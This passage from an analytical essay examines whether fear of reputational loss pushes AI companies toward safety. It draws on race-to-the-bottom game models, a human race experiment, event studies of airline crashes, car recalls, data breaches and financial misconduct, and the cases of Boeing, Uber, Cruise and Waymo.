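Competition complicates matters even when L is exactly right. In the model, two firms can either release in the first period, which reveals whether their systems are safe, or spend that period testing. Suppose tests are perfect, both systems are safe or both are unsafe, and the risk is 20 percent. A firm that releases first keeps 80 percent of the market if the other follows. Using the same profits and an L of $500 million, the expected payoffs over two equally important periods are:

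| Firm's choice | Other firm tests | Other firm releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $40 million | $16 million |
| Release early | $44 million | $30 million |

Each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early, and each expects $30 million instead of the $40 million it would expect if both waited. This is a race to the bottom, even though the same accident loss would have given a company without competitors the right incentive to invest in safety.

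Adding a reputational loss of $100 million raises L to $600 million. A firm that releases early while the other tests now expects $24 million, which is less than it would expect from testing too. But if it expects the other to release early, it can expect $20 million from doing the same and still only $16 million from testing. Both firms testing and both releasing early are now equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by FOMO, the "fear of missing out". L would have to exceed $640 million to rule it out here. A moderate concern for reputation may therefore make restraint possible without guaranteeing it, and a believable promise to wait could do more than a further increase in the penalty.

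Choi and colleagues find that a larger advantage for the first firm makes a race to the bottom more likely. So does greater similarity between the firms' systems, because a firm whose system is safe then has to worry that its rival's is safe too. But similarity can also lead firms to release too little, too late. If one firm's release reveals whether the other's system is safe, and private tests reveal little, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. A stronger fear of accidents would then make the problem worse.

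### Who bears the loss

Most companies that use AI buy it from a developer. Tsoy gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots run on a single developer's model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the developer can make such advice less likely by paying for more safety training.

In Tsoy's model, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. The business it takes is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. With five agencies that sell moderately similar services, an agency's profit is about 2.3 times as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's profit would be. Competition here strengthens the effect of reputation, the opposite of what happens in a safety race.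 Stronger competition can still reduce safety spending overall, because each agency then has less business over which to spread the cost.

In the model, the developer suffers no direct reputational loss. Its only reward for safety is the share of the agencies' benefit that it receives through fees, so it may spend too little on safety. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately. With enough agencies, the developer may still do so much safety work that the agencies add none of their own, since its work benefits all of them at once.

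These results concern everyday faults such as toxic language or unqualified advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophes and assumes that AI doesn't let one agency drive out the rest, so being first brings no large reward. Spending more than is best for the industry may still not be enough for everyone else. The main welfare measure leaves out harm to consumers from accidents.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a similar supply chain without modeling reputation separately. They assume that a safer product brings in more revenue, which the developer shares with the business that adapts its model. They find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the business can make the product less safe.

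In a simple example, the developer raises safety to some level at a cost equal to the square of that level, and the business then adds more at a cost equal to the square of what it adds. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, which they split equally. Without a standard, each contributes 0.5, so the final level is 1. The developer earns 1 and spends 0.25, which leaves 0.75. If the law requires the business to reach 0.8, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the business to supply all of it. The developer then keeps 0.8, which is more than 0.75, so it stops contributing. A standard set below the existing level of safety therefore lowers safety from 1 to 0.8.

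This result qualifies Shapiro's argument that a legal minimum makes reputation more effective. Shapiro's firm makes the whole product, so it can't rely on another company to meet the legal minimum. Laufer and colleagues find that standards for both companies avoid the problem and can leave both better off. Tsoy models competition and the cost of accidents differently and doesn't find that weak standards backfire, so the result may not hold in every market.

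Reputation also constrains established companies more than newcomers. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes that a well-known AI company has to meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer to avoid reputational damage, because more people use its products and more officials watch it. Each company divides its training data between examples that improve performance and ones that improve safety. These goals partly conflict, so the established company gives up some performance to meet its stricter standard.

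The newcomer can therefore catch up with less data. Even if the established company had unlimited data, a newcomer could match its performance with a finite amount. With parameter values suited to language models, the data a newcomer needs grows at first in proportion to the established company's data, then more slowly, and eventually stops growing. In the slower phase, a 16-fold increase for the established company means an 8-fold increase for the newcomer. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the two companies' safety standards get closer.

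This is good news for competition, since a market leader's data may protect it less than people fear, but it is worrying for safety because customers may move to the company with the least to lose. The invented race model gives a similar result. If only one of the two firms can suffer a reputational loss, that firm chooses a safety level of 0.38, while its rival chooses 0.32 and wins 63 percent of the time. Even so, one firm's reputation makes both firms safer. The rival would choose only 0.25 if neither firm had a reputation, and it chooses a higher level here because a more careful opponent is easier to beat.

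It is unclear how far this applies to real newcomers, because Jagadeesan and colleagues assume, rather than show, that people judge newcomers less strictly. In Shapiro's theory, by contrast, newcomers are at a disadvantage until they have earned buyers' trust. For example, a bank may well avoid an unknown AI company that hobbyists are happy to try.

### Whether users keep checking

All of these models either take the detection probability as given or let firms reduce it. But customers also affect it, because they decide whether to check. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often and studies what happens when checking costs money.

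In the model, a user and a developer deal with each other for up to ten rounds. The developer earns 4 from each sale, being safe costs it 0.5, and officials fine an unsafe developer 0.1. A user who checks stops buying after one unsafe round. A safe developer averages 3.5 a round whether or not users check. An unsafe one averages only 0.39 over ten rounds if users check, but 3.9 if they buy without ever checking. When users never check, only the fine deters the developer from being unsafe, and the fine is smaller than the 0.5 it saves.

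Users can also start by checking every time, then check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row. Others do the same after three unsafe rounds, to see whether the developer has improved. Bashir and colleagues simulate large populations in which more profitable strategies spread. When checks are cheap, developers soon become safe, even though the fine is only a fifth of what safety costs them. When a check costs 0.5, an eighth of what a user gains from a safe product, behavior cycles: users stop checking once developers are safe, developers then become unsafe, and users start checking again. At a cost of 1, users check too little, developers become unsafe, and most users stop using AI.

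When AI companies behave well, people can therefore become less vigilant, which weakens the companies' reason to keep behaving well. This is a serious problem with relying on reputation alone, and it supports rules that make AI companies cheaper to check. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI needs both affordable checks and penalties larger than the cost of safety.

Each developer in the model is either always safe or always unsafe, so none earns trust for three rounds and then starts cutting corners. Shapiro's account of "milking" a reputation suggests that some real developers would, and users who become less careful after seeing a good record would be the easiest to exploit.

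Most people learn about AI companies from the news instead of checking for themselves. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, let users pay for reports that identify a developer correctly with probability q, or follow free reports that are no better than a coin toss. If everybody follows the paid reports, a safe developer makes a sale with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Safety then pays only if

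(2q − 1) × value of a sale > cost of safety.

If a sale is worth $10 and safety costs $4, the reports have to be right more than 70 percent of the time. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find that news coverage can keep developers acting safely without government rules, but not if the reports are unreliable or expensive, or if safety costs too much. They give the example of Apple, which apologized and changed its practice after the Guardian reported that contractors were listening to private Siri recordings. A newspaper could verify that story, but it is much harder to report accurately on whether a company has done enough to prevent a rare disaster, so reports are probably least accurate where the harm would be greatest.

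Users can also rely on the reputation of regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that safe development required users to withhold trust from developers unless regulators were effective. A developer's own conduct may then matter little. In the version used in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a developer that pays for safety sells nothing if the regulator has a reputation for leniency.

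Buscemi and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the parts of user, developer and regulator. In single games, making trust depend on the regulator's reputation increased trust and made development safer among GPT-4o players, but trust stayed low among Mistral Large players. Because the result depended on the language model, the experiment is poor evidence of how people would behave.

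### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants in a race and told them that each was a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. Races lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from then on, and averaged nine rounds. The player who got furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

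Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Each round uses the payoffs from Han and colleagues' model with a detection probability of zero. Customers couldn't catch an unsafe player, so the experiment doesn't test whether customers' distrust restrains a race. But the players could see each other's choices, so each had a reputation with one competitor.

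Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no significant difference. They also expected a separate test of each person's appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't.

Among the other patterns in the choices of 338 participants, the clearest was that people responded to their opponents. When both players were level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds that their next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last choice had been unsafe. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

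The expected payoffs help to explain this. For players who make the same choice throughout an average race, they are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 percent risk, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the opponent does. At both 60 and 90 percent, the best response is to match the opponent, whether safe or unsafe, so it isn't so surprising that people treated these two risks alike.

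The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that players who are behind take more risks, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that ignored players' first choices (p = 0.11). When a player had just been unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and note that they don't establish cause and effect. They also list reputational concerns among the features of real races that the experiment lacks.

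Adding customers would be a useful next experiment. If unsafe development carried a 50 percent chance of losing each round's revenue, a safe player facing an unsafe opponent would expect about 16 points. That is less than the 25 points from also developing unsafely when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but well above the 6 points when it is 90 percent. The models therefore predict that this much reputation would stop players from matching an unsafe opponent only where the private risk is already very high.

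### When a model can leave reputation out

A race model doesn't always need a separate term for reputation. In the invented model, the winner's expected payoff can also be written as

s·B − (1 − s)·d·L = s·(B + d·L) − d·L.

A race for a prize of 100 with an expected reputational loss of 25 after an accident is the same as a race for a prize of 125 in which the winner has to pay 25 whatever happens. In both, the winner gains 100 if there is no accident and loses an expected 25 if there is one. A modeler could therefore use the second description and predict the same safety level without mentioning reputation. Laufer and colleagues similarly make revenue rise with safety, and Tsoy adds reputational losses to the ordinary costs of using AI.

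This shortcut is harmless when the firm at fault bears the loss alone, all the firms have about as much to lose, and nothing under study changes the chance that people find out. Leaving reputation out is also harmless if the winner will never need anyone's trust again, because L is then close to zero. Racing to the Precipice comes close to this case, since a disaster in its model leaves the team that caused it with no future income to lose.

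The shortcut is misleading for predicting a policy's effects. Suppose a new law makes companies report every serious accident, which raises the detection probability in the invented model from 0.5 to 1. The safety level rises from 0.45 to 0.58, but a model with a fixed prize of 125 and a fixed charge of 25 would predict no change. It would also miss the fall to 0.31 if a scandal led customers to blame the whole industry for one company's accidents, and the fall to 0.30 if companies learned to hide their accidents. Residual safety is easy to misjudge for the same reason, since a precaution that wins no customers today may win them once an auditor can measure it.

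## What reputation has cost firms in other industries

The race models' results depend heavily on how much income a firm loses when people trace a failure to it. Nobody has a good estimate of this for AI companies, but economists have estimated it for other industries since the 1980s, mainly by measuring how share prices change after crashes, recalls, data breaches and fines.

### How to measure a loss of trust

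An event study estimates what a piece of news cost a company by comparing its share price with its likely price without the news. The researcher uses several months of ordinary trading to work out how closely the company's shares follow the market. Suppose they usually move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent the market moves. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of the news and the shares fall 1.8 percent, they have done 3 percentage points worse than expected. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $300 million. The researcher then subtracts the costs that don't depend on trust. If the company pays a $50 million fine, $70 million in damages and $30 million for repairs, the remaining $150 million is the estimated reputational loss. Share prices move for many reasons, so researchers average the results of dozens of events.

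This remainder can understate the reputational loss. If investors already saw a 40 percent chance of a recall that would cost the company $100 million, its market value was already $40 million lower, and the announcement lowers it by only another $60 million. The remainder can also overstate the loss, because it includes every cost the researcher didn't subtract, such as higher insurance premiums or lawsuits that investors expect. Bromiley and Marcus (1989) point out in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* that one recall may lead investors to expect more of them. The company's market value then falls by more than the cost of the recall, even if no customer has lost trust.

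An event study also measures what investors expect, not what customers do. It is most convincing when sales figures point the same way.

### Airline crashes

If a damaged reputation for safety hurts firms in any industry, it should hurt airlines. People fear crashes, and news reports of a crash name the airline. Insurance pays most of the direct costs, but an airline can't insure itself against passengers staying away.

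Airlines have paid only a small reputational penalty for accidents. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared American airlines' traffic after accidents with the traffic expected had the accidents not happened. They found little or no loss of passengers before deregulation and only weak signs of one afterwards. The airlines' share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was tiny compared with what the accidents cost society. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts the loss of traffic in Borenstein and Zimmerman's data, which run from 1960 to 1985, at 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand, or about 1 percent of a year's. He adds that an airline may have to cut its fares after a crash, in which case the number of passengers understates the damage.

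Savage also describes a study of Taiwan. After a crash, airlines there lost about 22 percent of their monthly traffic for an average of two and a half months before passengers returned. That is nearly 5 percent of a year's traffic, several times the American figure.

Passengers and investors may forgive an airline for a crash that wasn't its fault. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) tested this in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* by separating crashes the airline had caused, for example through pilot error, from the rest. An airline's share price fell significantly only after the crashes it had caused. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the fall, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. This supports the view that reputation can discourage cost-cutting on safety, because the airline at fault bears the penalty instead of sharing it with other airlines.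 One weakness is that investors had to guess at the cause from early reports, because investigators often need a year or more to establish why a plane crashed.

In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found large movements in share prices after accidents, but attributed them to investors' habit of treating airline shares as short-term investments. On their reading, the falls give airlines no direct reason to be safer.

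Losing 1 percent of a year's customers seems too small a penalty to explain how safe modern flying is. Airlines also face inspectors, lawsuits and insurers, and their pilots' own lives are at risk.

### Car recalls

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) gives the best-known estimate of the cost of recalls. It found that carmakers' shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls, and that competitors lost money too. Some economists concluded that stock-market losses are large enough to deter companies from selling dangerous products.

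Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate of the loss from car recalls has not held up well. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018) reports their figure as an average loss of 2.48 percent of share value over 11 days. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly repeated the work in 1988 after removing recalls too close together for their effects to be separated. The remaining 29 recalls showed an average loss of 0.31 percent, which was not statistically significant. The 1988 study also found no significant loss for competitors. Stephan's own test of 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016, each involving at least 250,000 cars, found no average effect. Stephan's paper is an undergraduate thesis and lists no rule for excluding overlapping recalls, so the 1988 result deserves more weight.

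Bromiley and Marcus identified 147 major recalls in four periods between 1967 and 1983 and studied the 91 that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at in the previous year. Share prices recovered most of their losses about a week after the announcement. The lasting losses were mostly in 1977 and 1978, when American regulators enforced the recall program vigorously, and at Chrysler, a vulnerable company. So investors seem to have cared about recalls mainly when they expected officials to order more of them, or when the company could hardly afford one.

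Bromiley and Marcus also ask how a manager would learn about a penalty that appears only in averages. A manager takes part in a handful of recalls and sees the share price rise after some of them. In an earlier study of companies accused of bribery, fraud and similar offenses, the share price rose in over 40 percent of cases. A financial officer at Ford noticed that the shares fell on the day the company won an acquittal over its Pinto car and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut. He decided that the stock market was a poor guide to the company's performance. An average loss of 2 percent won't deter a manager who thinks this way, even if the estimate is correct.

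Recalls outside the car industry may be more costly. *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth* (Davidson and Worrell, 1992) found that share prices fell after these recalls, and fell further when the company had to replace the product or refund its price. The larger fall may reflect the cost of replacements and refunds as much as any loss of trust.

Recalls seem to make cars safer even if investors react little to them. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later. A carmaker may improve because repairs are expensive, because regulators are watching, or because its engineers have learned what went wrong. Some of the improvement could also be chance, since an unusually bad year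 tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) studied American car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that makers with a reputation for quality lost more market share after a recall than makers without one. Customers might have given trusted makers the benefit of the doubt, but they may instead have reacted more strongly because they expected better. The larger loss should make a trusted company more careful, but it also gives the company more to gain by hiding a fault, so the finding is reassuring only where faults are hard to hide.

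Rhee and Haunschild also found that the penalty for well-regarded carmakers was milder when buyers had few close substitutes.

### When buyers have few alternatives

Boeing developed its 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, its only large competitor, which had begun selling a version of its A320 that burned less fuel. Boeing put larger engines on an existing design, which was quicker than designing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down automatically. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months.

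Airlines that wanted to punish Boeing had few alternatives. Airbus had sold its competing planes years in advance, so a new customer would face a long wait, and it would also have to retrain its pilots and mechanics. In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the owner of British Airways announced that it intended to buy 200 of them. Airlines canceled hundreds of orders in 2020, but many would have done so anyway because the pandemic had emptied their planes. When a panel blew off another MAX in flight in January 2024, airlines still had thousands of the planes on order.

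Boeing lost billions of dollars in legal penalties and operating costs, but most of these would have been the same even if every customer had kept trusting it. In 2021, it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived American regulators about the software: $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $244 million fine. Grounded planes, late deliveries and repairs cost it billions more.

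Order counts could hide some reputational loss. A customer who agrees to buy 200 grounded planes is in a good position to demand a discount, and Boeing doesn't publish the prices airlines pay. Passengers also had little say, since few people choose a flight by the model of the plane. Still, the case is discouraging for anyone who expects lost customers to restrain a racing company. Most of Boeing's customers stayed even after its hurry in a close contest contributed to two disasters that were widely blamed on the company.

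### Data breaches

Data breaches are a closer comparison for AI companies, which hold many private conversations. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) examined 79 cases in which companies exposed personal information through hacking, lost equipment or careless handling. Share prices fell by about 0.6 percent over two days, but the loss then shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

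Averages like this combine serious breaches with trivial ones. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that shareholders lost roughly 1 percent when attackers stole personal financial information, such as card or Social Security numbers. That loss was larger than the attack's direct costs. Attacks without such a theft caused no significant loss. After thefts of financial information, sales growth also slowed at large companies and at retailers, so some customers apparently reacted.

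Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) tracked customers' reactions to a breach at one retailer in *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior*. Customers affected by the breach cut their spending by about a third compared with other customers. Many were still buying from the retailer but moved their purchases to sales channels that the breach had not touched. One retailer is weak evidence for a general rule, but a 1 percent fall in share price would not reveal a customer reaction this large.

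Studies of breaches can include only the ones that became public. If companies are more likely to keep quiet about the breaches that would hurt them most, the studies underestimate the average loss. And if investors assume that every company has breaches, news of one is little evidence that a particular company is careless.

The credit bureau Equifax is an exception to the small averages. In September 2017, it announced that attackers had stolen personal data on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans, and its shares lost about a third of their value within days. Yet its revenue rose slightly the next year, from $3.36 billion to $3.41 billion. Equifax earns its money from lenders and other businesses, while most of the people in its files had never chosen to deal with it and had no account to close. The businesses could choose only among a few large bureaus, and the theft hadn't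 made Equifax's reports less useful to them.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

The Equifax case suggests that reputation protects a company's paying customers much better than it protects everyone else. Studies of pollution and financial misconduct test this more systematically.

In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly studied companies that broke American environmental laws. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the fines were known for 148 of them. The companies' share prices fell significantly at the news, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. After subtracting the penalties, Karpoff and colleagues found no clear sign of a reputational loss.

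Studies of companies that misled investors reach a very different result. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined companies that American regulators had caught falsifying their accounts. Of every $100 these companies lost in market value, about $67 was due to lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the amount due to legal penalties. Most of the rest was the correction of share prices that the false accounts had inflated.

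Comparing a study of polluters with a study of fraudsters is risky because the companies, laws and methods differ. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares both kinds of harm under the same regulators. Its data are also unusually clean, because British regulators at the time said nothing until an investigation was over, then announced the offense and the penalty together. In the United States, news of misconduct tends to come out in pieces over several years. Investor lawsuits were also practically unknown in Britain, so share prices weren't reacting to the prospect of them.

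Armour and colleagues started with 341 enforcement cases from 2001 to 2011 and kept the 83 that involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then removed cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, or other news about the company came out at the same time. The table gives averages for the remaining 40 cases over the three days around the announcement, as a percentage of the company's market value.

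| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Change in market value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

On average, companies that hurt their customers or investors lost about 7.5 times as much in reputation as they paid in fines and compensation, and their share prices had not recovered ten days later. Companies that hurt outsiders paid less in total and, on average, lost nothing measurable beyond what they paid.

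Armour and colleagues report that reputational losses are nearly nine times the size of fines. That figure combines both groups and leaves out compensation. With compensation included, the ratio is about five.

The weak part of the study is the group of 14 cases, which is so small that even a true average loss of 2 percent could go undetected, although the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Half of the 14 were failures to report transactions properly, which had no obvious victims. Investors may have ignored some of these cases because they seemed trivial rather than because the victims were strangers. Still, the average fine was higher for harm to outsiders, which suggests that regulators took the cases seriously. When Armour and colleagues restored most of the cases they had removed, for a total of 80, the pattern was weaker but in the same direction.

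Four of the 14 cases, which involved banks that broke anti-money-laundering rules, are especially relevant to AI. These banks resemble an AI company whose chatbot writes a scam letter, since the customer is satisfied and the victims are strangers. Four cases can't establish much on their own, but they belong to a group in which investors expected no loss of business.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the 2005 analysis of pollution violations, got the same result, and then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less after these than after the earlier ones, and the average reputational loss was again insignificant. Public concern about the environment apparently hasn't made customers much more willing to punish polluters, or at least investors don't expect it to.

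The size of the reputational loss for harming customers and investors is less certain. Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) studied a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller losses than earlier work had. Armour and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that the sample included many minor cases. If so, the large multiples apply to serious misconduct, not to every complaint a company receives.

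The theory of repeated sales explains the pattern. A customer who learns that a bank has cheated other customers has reason to fear for her own money, and she will ask for better terms or leave. If she learns that the bank has been careless about money laundering, her own account is as safe as before. She might still leave on principle, or because she thinks the bank is careless about other things too. The British results suggest that investors don't expect many customers to reason this way. Volkswagen belongs partly to both groups, since it deceived its buyers and also polluted the air for everyone else.

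In an article for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers, because reputation does so little to deter harm to outsiders. Legal penalties may also deter it poorly. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), a forerunner of the pollution study, found that penalties for polluters varied widely and were hard to predict, which makes it hard for a company to weigh a shortcut against the possible fine.

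### Why airlines don't advertise safety

Airlines hardly ever tell customers how safe they are. Savage finds this surprising at first, because an airline known to be safer could charge more and avoid competing on price alone. Airlines also rarely mention their rivals' safety records, and the records of similar airlines in the same region are usually impossible to tell apart statistically.

Part of the explanation is that passengers can't check how safe an airline is. Crashes are so rare that a careless airline can go years without one, and even experts struggle to link training or maintenance budgets to the number of accidents. An airline that paid for extra safety couldn't convince passengers that it was worth a higher fare. By the same reasoning, an airline close to bankruptcy might cut maintenance and keep charging the normal fare.

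The other part concerns collective reputation. An advertisement that calls one airline safer than another reminds people that planes crash, which may put them off flying altogether. In a 1970s survey that Savage describes, people rated 30 common risks by how much dread they caused, and flying came first, well ahead of handguns and motorcycles. According to research by the historian Richard Popp, cited in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), airlines had unwritten rules by the 1930s against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash.

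Airlines' silence about safety is only indirect evidence that they share a reputation, since they might also stay silent if passengers didn't believe safety claims. The study of Taiwan provides more direct evidence. After a crash, other airlines temporarily lost about 5 percent of their traffic, rather than gaining traffic from passengers who were avoiding the airline at fault. The evidence from car recalls is mixed, because Jarrell and Peltzman found losses for competitors, but these disappeared when Hoffer and colleagues corrected the sample.

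If no airline can win passengers by being safer, advertising cannot drive a race to the top on safety. Carmakers have partly avoided this problem. They can advertise safety because independent testers crash new models and publish ratings, so a buyer can compare two cars without waiting for an accident or trusting the maker.

Gioino thinks Anthropic is making a mistake that airlines learned to avoid. In her view, Amodei talks about safety so much that he makes the whole industry seem dangerous. She cites the damage to Pan Am, which ran a campaign in the 1980s to reassure passengers about security. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The campaign must have made the bombing more embarrassing, but the bombing would have been a disaster for any airline, and Pan Am had been in financial trouble for years. The case is therefore little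 evidence of how much advertising safety harms a company in ordinary times.

Amodei's audience also differs from an airline's. He has told Fortune that putting safety first reassures the businesses that buy Anthropic's models. A company's purchasing department compares suppliers, asks about their controls and expects to discuss what could go wrong. The same message could win contracts from businesses and frighten the public. An airline sells mostly to nervous individuals, so the message would mainly frighten its customers.

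### What carries over to AI companies

The difference between customers and outsiders probably applies to AI as well, because it depends on who can take their business elsewhere, not on the technology. An AI company should expect to lose money if it leaks its customers' conversations or deletes their files. It should expect to lose much less, apart from any legal penalties or compensation, when someone uses its model to defraud a stranger. Business customers could change this if they feared being associated with the fraud, but investors in British banks evidently didn't expect that.

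The size of the loss is harder to apply to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have had no public share price for almost all of their existence, so nobody can run an event study on their past failures. Investors set a private company's value when it raises money, perhaps once or twice a year, and by then the effect of a leak or an accident is hard to separate from the effects of new products and growing sales. Google and Meta do have share prices, but most of their income comes from advertising, so even a serious failure of an AI product might barely move them. Armour and colleagues also found that larger companies lose a smaller percentage of their value.

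If the British average applied to an AI company worth $1 trillion, getting caught in misconduct against its customers would cost it 2.31 percent of its value, or about $23 billion, in lost reputation. But all of these studies cover only companies that were caught. If the chance of being caught is 1 in 5, the expected loss falls to $4.6 billion, and a shortcut that adds more than half a percent to the company's value is worth taking. In a close race, a head start of a few months could easily be worth that much. Bromiley and Marcus did a similar calculation for a carmaker facing a recall of 1.5 million vehicles, and concluded that the stock market deters defects only if enforcement is vigorous and a recall is very likely.

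Studies of airlines and carmakers could underestimate the pressure that reputation puts on AI companies. Many AI customers can switch more easily than an airline can replace its planes. A programmer may be able to try a competitor's model the same afternoon, although many businesses will take longer to switch. AI companies could also lose scarce researchers after a scandal, an effect there was no reason to look for in those studies. But rapid market growth can hide a loss of trust, because new customers replace the ones who leave.

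None of the studies covers the kind of accident that worries AI researchers most. Apart from self-driving car firms, AI companies have had nothing that resembles a plane crash, and even a plane crash is small next to an attack on a power grid or an engineered disease. A much larger disaster might bring a much larger penalty, since customers who forgive one crash may not forgive thousands of deaths. But most of the victims would be outsiders, and these studies find almost no reputational penalty for injuring outsiders.

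## What AI companies have lost and gained through their safety records

Self-driving cars are the AI industry's closest equivalent to airliners, because when one hurts somebody, the public learns which company built it and investigators can usually work out why it happened. Uber and General Motors both gave up their self-driving programs after such accidents, although passengers refusing to ride was not the reason in either case.

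### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test. Uber closed its operation there, laid off about 300 test drivers, and didn't resume self-driving tests on public roads until December.

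Investors were more forgiving. In April 2019, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving program at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber handed the program to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020, in a deal that reportedly valued it at about $4 billion. By then the program was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had cut demand for Uber's ordinary rides. Uber lost nine months of testing after the crash, a serious loss in a race, but the crash had little visible effect on the price investors paid in 2019.

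Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, did much worse after a less deadly accident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first accounts to officials left out the dragging. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what they could do. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. It later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

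GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. These were real problems, since Cruise had been losing around $2 billion a year, but the suspension had made them worse by keeping its cars off the road while a competitor expanded. Most of the damage came from officials who no longer believed what Cruise told them. After Uber's crash, prosecutors had charged the safety driver and declined to charge the company, but Cruise had no driver in the car to share the blame.

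The competitor was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco throughout. It was giving 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024 and about 400,000 by February 2026, when it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Waymo publishes crash data that compare well with human drivers' records, which has probably helped it enter new cities. But it also had more money and better technology than most of its competitors, and it has kept growing despite recalls and accidents of its own.

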